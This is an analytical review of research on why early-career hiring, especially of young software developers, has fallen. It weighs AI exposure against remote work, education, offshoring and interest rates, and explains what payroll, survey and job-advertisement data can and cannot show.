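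Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements in the four countries between 2017 and 2025. AI exposure and remote work both seemed to matter when they looked at each separately. Occupations two standard deviations more exposed to AI had a junior share of new hires about 5 percentage points lower by 2025, and the figure for remote work was much the same. When they put both into one regression, the effect of remote work stayed and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that by 2025 about one in twenty new hires of financial analysts had shifted from junior to senior compared with carpenters, who can't work from home.

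Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that had not, matching them on how exposed their occupations were to AI and to remote work. Firms that had offered remote work hired a smaller share of juniors in 2023 to 2025. This is better evidence than exposure scores because it uses what firms actually did. But firms choose whether to offer remote work, and a firm that already wanted experienced people might offer it to attract them. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that the average worker would give up about 8% of pay for the option.

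Lambert and Schindler's main comparison measured remote work from real job offers. They had no similar measure of which firms had adopted AI, so they used ratings of what AI might do. The better-measured cause tends to look more important in such a comparison. They simulated random errors in the AI measure and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to reverse the result. But the simulation doesn't cover errors that grow as AI improves, because those would not be random.

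Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. They report that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while unemployment among experienced graduates fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. The rise came from occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering. In occupations that are harder to do remotely, such as mechanical engineering, young graduates' relative position worsened in 2020 and then recovered.

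That estimate treats the extra unemployment in remotable occupations as the result of remote work. Emanuel and her co-authors found that the difference persists when they hold AI exposure constant, and it began too early for AI to have caused it. But their figure ends in 2024, before coding agents became widespread, and Deming reports that remote work has leveled off at about 25% of US workdays. If remote work were the only cause, young graduates' unemployment should also have leveled off, after some delay. The New York Fed (2026) reports a rate of 5.6% in March 2026 for graduates aged 22 to 27, up from 3.6% in March 2019.

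Either AI or remote work could explain the contrast between software and mechanical engineering, because software engineers are both more exposed to AI and more able to work from home. Modestino and Cheng also found this contrast in job advertisements.

Even after its offices reopened, the retailer continued to hire more experienced people for teams whose members worked in different places. Interest rates and taxes were the same for every team, so distance between colleagues is the most likely reason.

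#### The Stanford replication

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reach a different result with the same measure of remote work, which Lambert and Schindler shared with them. Controlling for it reduced the estimated fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations from 0.179 to 0.152. With an older measure of whether people can do a job from home, the estimate was 0.173. Among occupations that people can't do from home, where remote work should have no effect, young people's employment still grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, which include bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists.

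They then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of hires in the payroll data, so the difference must come mostly from the data. LinkedIn profiles record what people choose to publish, and some groups of workers publish much less than others. The two teams also define juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the post, as Hosseini and Lichtinger do, while the Stanford replication uses age. A 24-year-old with the title "software engineer II" could count as junior by age but not by seniority.

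Age is the more direct measure of whether young people are getting hired, and payroll records are more reliable than LinkedIn profiles, but the LinkedIn data cover four countries and more employers. Neither set of results rules out a role for both causes, and Lambert and Schindler say their results don't exclude strong effects of AI.

#### Remote work as a path to AI

Remote work may also affect hiring by making AI easier to adopt. Deming argues that remote work forced offices to turn spoken, informal routines into tickets, shared documents and chat threads, which AI can read. He compares this with shipping containers, which made cargo uniform enough for cranes to handle. Gregor Schubert tested a related idea with job advertisements in *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026). UCLA Anderson Review reports that firms that had invested heavily in remote work during the pandemic later adopted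 generative AI faster than similar firms, and are now also cutting remote hiring faster.

If remote work made AI easier to adopt, a regression cannot cleanly divide the decline between the two, because part of it would not have happened without both.

Remote work also let firms hire people who live farther away. Deming notes that fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace in 2019, compared with more than 12% of new hires today. A software company that once had to train local graduates can now recruit an experienced developer in another state. This gives firms a reason to avoid beginners even if they could train them well remotely.

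### Education

Graduates do most of the work in the occupations that AI affects most, so anything that harms young graduates could look like an effect of AI. The pandemic may have harmed them by disrupting their schooling. Someone who was 15 when schools closed in 2020 would typically finish university in 2027, so weaker preparation could still affect new graduates for years.

Controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree changes the Stanford results more than any other control. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did this, the relative fall in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations halved, from 0.18 to 0.09, and was only weakly significant. In their other sample, of firms with records since 2021, the fall shrank from 0.19 to 0.06 and was no longer significant.

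As with the earlier test of codified knowledge, the lower figure is right if graduates face a slump unrelated to AI, because the control then removes a confounder, a separate cause that happens to go along with AI exposure. If AI's effect comes through education, the higher figure is right.

An invented example shows why the data can't easily settle this. Its figures are changes in young people's employment relative to jobs that employ few graduates and have little exposure to AI.

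| Type of occupation | If graduates face a separate slump | If AI hits graduate work hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, mostly graduates | −18% | −18% |
| Exposed, few graduates | −9% | −9% |
| Little exposed, mostly graduates | −9% | 0% |

The two accounts differ only in the last row, and almost no occupations fit it. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, the Stanford team found none in which more than 35% of workers had a degree. The closest substitute is graduate occupations with moderate exposure, where young people's employment fell almost as much as in highly exposed ones. That favours a separate slump, but such a slump can't explain the gap among occupations with few graduates.

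Frank and colleagues have evidence against the idea that AI has devalued what universities teach. They used about three million course syllabuses to estimate how much each graduate's programme overlapped with tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with the most overlap found first jobs faster and earned more. The opposite would be expected if AI had made their knowledge redundant. However, the differences are small, the syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier, and students who choose such programmes may be stronger candidates anyway.

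### Offshoring and the supply of graduates

An employer used to working with a developer in another state may decide to hire one in another country, where pay is lower. US payroll records would then show the same missing junior post as if AI had taken over the work. The Stanford team found slower growth in AI-exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as receptionist. Firms can't easily move those jobs abroad, which suggests that offshoring is not the whole explanation. That test doesn't cover developers, whose work is among the easiest to move. But offshoring should also reduce the number of experienced US developers, and that number has grown. US tax law discourages offshoring too, because firms must still spread the cost of software development done abroad over 15 years, while they can again deduct the cost of domestic development at once.

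More people are also looking for junior software jobs. By 2022, US universities were awarding more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees a year in computer and information sciences, roughly twice as many as a decade earlier. Each opening therefore attracts more applicants, which helps explain why so many graduates describe the search as hopeless. But the growth in applicants can't explain why fewer young people work as developers. If demand had stayed the same, firms would have filled their posts more easily and probably paid less, and young employment would have risen or stayed the same. Instead, base pay grew slightly faster for young developers than for older ones after 2022.

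### Which causes fit which pattern

There are three patterns to explain. Hiring has slowed at all ages, young workers have lost more ground than older ones, and young workers have lost the most in occupations exposed to AI.

| Cause | Slower hiring at all ages | Young workers hit harder | Young workers in exposed jobs hit hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Yes | Yes, since training pays back late | Only if exposed jobs are more sensitive to rates, which is in dispute |
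| Pandemic over-hiring | Yes, mainly in technology | Partly, since a young age band shrinks faster | Until firms had worked off the surplus |
| Section 174 | In software | Little | No, outside software |
| Remote work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker schooling or a graduate slump | No | Yes | Yes, since exposed jobs employ more graduates |
| Offshoring | In remotable work | Unclear | Possibly, in remotable work |
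| More computer science graduates | No | In unemployment, not in headcount | No |

A weak economy accounts for much of the general slowdown. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* finds that the business cycle is the main influence on young people's outcomes. It also finds that demand for AI skills explains a meaningful share of the recent decline in those outcomes, because it raises what employers expect of first-time applicants. AI can therefore affect beginners without doing any of their work.

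Remote work and education are the strongest alternative explanations for the third pattern, because both affect young people and largely the same occupations as AI does. But neither explains why young people's employment fell mainly where people use Claude to automate tasks, as the Stanford team found. The team also grouped states by how much their workers use Claude. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment had fallen about 19% in the group of states with the heaviest use, and had fallen least in the group with the lightest. The states that use Claude most may also have more technology firms and more remote work, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the causes.

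AI's effect is hardest to separate from other causes among software developers, because nearly all of those causes apply to them. The best evidence against the other causes comes from tellers, clerks and receptionists, to whom most of those causes don't apply. This evidence supports the view that AI has reduced the hiring of beginners somewhere in the economy, but it can't show how much of the fall among young developers is due to AI.

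## What each kind of labour data can and cannot show

To measure how much of the fall in employment among young developers is due to AI, researchers would need records of every US worker's age, occupation, start date and reason for leaving, and of which employers use AI and for what. No such data set exists, so researchers combine incomplete sources. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would ideally have frequent records of all employment with age and occupation codes, but even those would leave out the use of AI.

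| Source | What it records | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records (ADP) | Start and end of each job, with age, occupation and base pay | A month or two | Other firms' staff, freelancers, why a job ended |
| Matched employer-employee records (Census Bureau) | Hires, exits and earnings by age and industry | Nine months or more | Occupation, why a job ended |
| Household surveys | Whether people work, and in what occupation | Days for the monthly survey, most of a year for the annual one | Precise figures for small groups such as young developers |
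| Turnover survey | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs by industry | About six weeks | Age and occupation |
| Résumé sites | Job histories that people publish | Several months | People who update late or have no profile |
| Job advertisements | Vacancies, titles and required skills | Days | Whether anyone got the job |
| Unemployment claims | People who lose a job and claim benefits | Days or weeks | People whom nobody hired, most people who quit |
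| Layoff notices and company statements | Planned cuts, sometimes with a reason | None, or ahead of the cut | Posts left empty, most small cuts |
| Displaced Worker Survey | Jobs lost to closures, lack of work or abolished posts | Up to about two and a half years | People whom nobody hired and, in its main count, most beginners |

Only the payroll records show both age and occupation and are available quickly, which is why much of the debate depends on data from the firms that happen to use ADP.

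### Fewer hires or more exits

Payroll and Census Bureau records count job starts and ends but don't give the reason a job ended. The turnover survey separates quits from layoffs, but it reports by industry rather than by occupation or age, so it can't show how many young developers were laid off.

Ahn and Carollo estimated vacancies by occupation by dividing each industry's vacancies in the same proportions as its online job advertisements. Since 2023, vacancies per unemployed person have stayed below their pre-pandemic level for workers highly exposed to AI in industries that use it heavily, while they have largely recovered for workers with little exposure. This suggests weaker demand for exposed workers, but errors in the advertisement data carry over into the estimates.

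Small changes in layoffs also don't show up in national figures. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lowered its count of layoffs and discharges for December 2025 by 96,000, to 1.7 million (BLS, 2026). If about 200,000 of the 2.5 million US developers are under 26, the revision equals nearly half that group.

Unemployment claims are a quicker and more direct check on layoffs. They miss graduates who never started work and some beginners who lose their jobs, since someone dismissed two months into a first job may not have earned enough to qualify.

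Layoff notices show only large cuts. US law requires most employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, so a firm that dismisses four junior developers doesn't have to file a notice.

In the Displaced Worker Survey, people report why they lost their jobs. Its latest count, for 2023 to 2025, is 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers, about a quarter more than the 2.6 million that BLS's *Worker Displacement* (2024) reported for 2021 to 2023. By January 2026, 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women in the latest group had left the labour force, according to BLS's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026).

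The rise shows that job losses among established workers are increasing, but not that AI is the cause. According to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*, manufacturing's share of these losses grew from 17% to 19%. Professional and business services, which include many software contractors, made up 16%. The survey runs every other January, so the 2028 survey will be the first to cover 2026.

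### Gone, or moved to another employer

A junior job that disappears from a company's US payroll may have moved abroad, or the work may have gone to a freelancer or a smaller firm. Axios reported in January 2026 that firms in the Federal Reserve's Cleveland district were relying on subcontractors and requiring approval to replace workers who left. The report drew on the Fed's Beige Book, which collects comments from businesses around the country.

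Spending records can show some of the work that payrolls leave out. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks what thousands of firms paid online freelance marketplaces and AI companies. Firms that had spent heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT's release later spent less on them and more on AI. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. Either AI does the same work very cheaply, or firms cut most of their freelance spending for other reasons.

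Household surveys count workers regardless of who employs them, so a developer who leaves an ADP client for a five-person start-up still counts as a developer. But the surveys cover only people living in the United States, so a job that moves to Poland looks like a lost job. To see that it moved, researchers need the employer's headcount abroad, which they can estimate roughly from résumé profiles because these cover several countries.

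### Why two sources disagree about the same young workers

The American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau, can be used to check the payroll results. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 13.2 percentage points less in the ADP data and 2.2 points less in the survey.

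Sampling error can't explain the disagreement, because the survey's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points less growth to 1.1 points more, well short of the 13.2 points less in the ADP data. The ADP sample contains only full-time employees, but limiting the survey to full-time civilian employees reduced its gap slightly, to 1.9 points, which moved it further from the ADP result.

Breaking the figures down by sector is more helpful:

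| Young workers, 2022 to 2024 | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −0.132 | −0.022 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −0.231 | −0.213 |
| Education, health and public administration | −0.074 | +0.245 |

The sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, where many developers work. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers do much better than less exposed ones in the survey. If that sector employed about a third of young workers, it could explain roughly all of the disagreement.

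Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. If 1,000 respondents in a job each represent 100 people in one year and 110 in a later one, estimated employment rises by 10% even though the survey found the same number of workers. The Bureau substantially revised the population estimates behind the 2024 weights after improving its method for counting migrants. It advises users to compare percentages and averages instead of totals where possible, but the Stanford comparison depends on totals.

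When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues counted respondents without weights, the survey's overall gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, less than a quarter of the increase needed to match the ADP figure. In education, health and public administration, the difference in favour of exposed workers fell by about 13 points, to roughly 12, but still had the opposite sign from ADP's. Unweighted counts are only a rough check, because respondents do not perfectly represent the population.

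The ADP sample may also be unrepresentative. It has more large firms, manufacturing and AI-exposed occupations than the whole economy, and fewer shops, restaurants and very small employers. The Stanford team worries in particular that the missing jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample. The sample covers about 3% of US payroll jobs. If it covers a similar share of young people's AI-exposed jobs, other firms could absorb all the missing ones by increasing their own number of such jobs by less than half a percent, which no national survey could detect.

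The agreement between ADP and the household survey in professional, information and financial services is some evidence that developers' jobs did not just move to other US firms in those sectors. If they had, the survey should have found a much smaller gap there than ADP did. The evidence is limited because the survey's interval for those sectors runs from 7 to 35 points, and its estimate covers accountants and analysts as well as developers. The comparison also stops in 2024, before much of the recent improvement in coding agents. By mid-2026, the ADP gap had widened to about 20.5 points.

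The payroll figures are probably a fair guide to the direction of change, and perhaps to its size in white-collar services, but a poor guide to its size across the economy.

### Cancelled or postponed

None of these sources records a decision not to hire. Axios reported that an IT services company told Federal Reserve officials it had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". While the pause lasts, nobody outside the company can tell whether it will become permanent.

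Suppose a firm that usually hires 50 beginners a year hires only 20 a year for two years, leaving it 60 short. If it postponed those hires, it should later hire more than 50 a year until it has caught up. If it no longer needs the posts, it will stay near 20. It might also return to 50 without catching up, so that the slowdown was temporary but the 60 hires were never made. Telling these cases apart requires several years of hiring records for the same firms.

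Job advertisements should show a recovery sooner, but they have become harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Emma Wiles and John Horton showing that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling. If firms placed 1,000 advertisements and made 300 hires one year, then used AI to write 1,200 advertisements and made 240 hires the next, advertisements would be up 20% and hires down 20%.

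That possibility weakens the evidence from the recent rise in software postings. It also applies to a Federal Reserve study by Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber, cited by SIEPR, that found no evidence that AI adoption had reduced firms' job postings. Steady postings could hide a drop in hiring, so researchers need to check them against payroll records or the turnover survey.

### What employers say about AI

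Companies increasingly name AI when they announce layoffs. By the end of May 2026, US employers had blamed AI for 87,714 planned job cuts that year, or 22% of the year's total to that point. These figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job-cut announcements (Ellison, 2026).

US employers blamed AI for 22% of the job cuts they announced, but those cuts would equal only about 1% of all layoffs and discharges over five months, even if every planned cut took place. This estimate assumes that layoffs and discharges continue at December's rate of 1.7 million a month, or about 8.5 million in five months. Most dismissals are never announced, so the 22% mainly reflects what companies choose to say in public.

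Their explanations may also be wrong. SIEPR suggests that some companies are reducing staff they hired during the pandemic, or freeing up cash to invest in AI. In the second case AI is a reason for the layoffs, but it has not taken over the dismissed workers' tasks. SIEPR also cites reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs. Blaming AI can hide a shortage of customers and make a company look modern.

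These statements are even less useful for tracking entry-level hiring, because companies rarely announce that they have left a job unfilled. Researchers can ask firms about this privately in surveys. In Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Even managers who answer honestly may not know how many people their firm would have hired without AI.

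### Why AI adopters and other firms are a poor experiment

The ADP records can't show whether firms that use AI hire fewer young people, because the firms are anonymous and researchers can't match them to data on AI use. Hosseini and Lichtinger found fewer junior jobs at firms that recruit AI specialists, but two studies that measured AI use more directly did not find that adopters cut junior jobs.

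In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development. They linked the answers of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly employment records up to December 2024. They compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point on the early-career share of staff. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. The share fell by about 0.6 points, from roughly 8%, so adoption would account for less than a quarter of the fall.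 The results for software developers alone are much less precise.

The American study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), found gains. It used payment records from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, to see when 21,559 US firms began paying for AI, and matched those firms to staff profiles from Revelio Labs. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months.

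Kharazian and colleagues ranked firms that had adopted AI by their AI spending per employee and compared each with similar firms that adopted later. The top third spent an average of about $34 per employee a month, and their headcount grew 10.2% over the next two years relative to later adopters. Their entry-level headcount grew 12.0%, and their entry-level engineering headcount grew about 6%. The rest spent about $3 per employee and had no significant change. Firms in the top third were small, averaging 27 staff, of whom about ten were entry-level, so the gain was roughly one junior employee per firm.

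These results seem to contradict the idea that AI is reducing junior hiring, but Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the Stanford study, and Bouke Klein Teeselink argue that such comparisons have four problems. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize them, firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption badly, firms may act before they adopt, and one firm's adoption can affect its rivals.

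#### Firms choose to adopt

Growing firms are more likely to buy AI. In the Ramp data, the typical adopter had grown 6.0% in the year before it adopted, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Among adopters, 34% had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared adopters with firms that adopted later.

That removes much of the difference, but companies also choose when to adopt. A start-up that raises money in March may use it to hire engineers and buy coding tools in April. The comparison would then make growth that came from the investment look like an effect of the tools. Heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from later adopters' in three of the 11 months tested before adoption. Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such month.

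The bias could also go the other way. *Position* (2026) points out that labour shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI. A company that can't find junior developers and buys a coding agent instead would seem to have cut junior hiring because of AI.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by assigning each EU firm the adoption rate of its US peers, which the EU firm's own hiring plans can't influence. With this method, AI raised productivity by 4% and had no adverse effect on firms' employment. However, a boom in the same industry in the US and the EU could still raise US adoption and EU hiring together, and total employment is a poor measure of early-career hiring.

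#### Researchers measure adoption badly

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. According to Kharazian and colleagues, the Census Bureau found that 17% to 20% of US firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, while a survey of executives found 78% in November 2025. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the discrepancy in firm data to survey design. For example, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods and services until it broadened the question in November 2025.

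Payment records miss AI that employees pay for themselves or that is built into other software. Surveys of official policy miss unofficial use. In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to support their use, and the share was nearly twice as high where employers had active initiatives.

Comparing workplaces that use more AI with workplaces that use less makes any effect on hiring look smaller than it is, because both use some AI. Suppose junior hiring falls by 1% for every 10% of staff who use AI. A workplace where 80% use it hires 8% fewer juniors than it would have without AI, and one where 40% use it hires 4% fewer. Comparing the two would suggest a loss of about 4%, half the true effect at the first workplace.

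#### Firms act before they adopt

A firm may stop hiring because it expects AI to improve, even if it hasn't adopted any. A study that compares adopters with non-adopters would count this firm as a non-adopter, so its missing hires would make adopters look better. Humlum and Vestergaard mention the wider economy and hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as possible reasons why early-career jobs fell at both adopters and non-adopters. Their comparison can rule out a large difference between the two groups of workplaces, but not an effect on both.

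#### One firm's adoption affects its rivals

If two software firms each have 100 junior developers and one adopts AI, the adopter might win customers from the other and grow to 105 juniors while the other shrinks to 85. An exposure study that covered both firms would find a loss of ten junior jobs, while an adoption study would find a 20-point gain for the adopter relative to the other firm.

This is one way the Ramp and Stanford results could both be right. The Ramp sample is also full of young, growing technology firms, while the Stanford sample has few very small firms. The Danish study ends in 2024, when workers mostly used chatbots instead of coding agents, so it can't show how agents have affected junior hiring since.

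### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations for the fall in early-career employment would leave different patterns in the data. Here, AI displacement means worker displacement caused by AI, and relocation means the work moves to another firm or country.

| | General hiring freeze | AI-slowed hiring | AI displacement | Relocation of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | Fall in most occupations | Fall most for beginners in work that AI can do | Fall in work that AI can do | Fall at the old location, rise at the new one |
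| Separations | Fall, because fewer people quit | No rise | Rise in exposed occupations | Rise if firms close teams, otherwise little change |
| Unemployment claims | Few new claims, but people claim for longer | Little change | Rise in exposed occupations | Rise if firms close teams |
| Age mix | Older in most occupations | Older in exposed occupations | Depends on whom firms dismiss | Older at the old location if junior work moves first |
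| Pay | Grows more slowly for most workers | Starting pay weakens if employers are willing to cut it | Dismissed workers earn less in their next jobs | Weakens in jobs that firms can move |

Data on job separations and unemployment claims distinguish AI displacement from a general hiring freeze and from hiring slowed by AI. Payroll records can show whether young developers are leaving jobs more often, and unemployment claims by occupation can show whether employers are pushing them out. A recession would also raise claims, so researchers should check whether claims rise more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Some beginners have too little work history to qualify for unemployment benefits, so researchers would need to ask them or their employers why the job ended.

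To distinguish relocation from the other three explanations, researchers need data on the place the work may have moved to. If a company hires fewer juniors in Texas and more in Poland, its own records by country and job level would show the move. A general freeze, AI-slowed hiring or AI displacement would give the company no reason to expand its junior workforce in Poland while shrinking the one in Texas. If the work moved to another US employer, household surveys should show steady employment among young developers even as it falls in the original company's payroll. Relocation and AI can also act together, since AI may make it easier for a small team abroad to do the work.

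A general hiring freeze and AI-slowed hiring are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both reduce hires without raising separations or unemployment claims, and a narrow young age band shrinks faster in either case. The most useful data would be each firm's hires by age and occupation, and a record of which tasks it gives to AI. AI-slowed hiring should be concentrated in those tasks and continue after sales pick up, whereas a general freeze should also reduce hiring for work that AI can't do and end when demand recovers.

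*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, links US tax records of individual workers' pay to Census Bureau surveys of AI use at their employers. Its early results, from surveys covering 2022 and 2023, show exposed workers gaining relative to others. As of July 2026, the analysis did not yet include the 2024 and 2025 surveys, which cover the arrival of coding agents. The tax form gives the worker's employer and pay but not the job title, so identifying junior developers will require another source.
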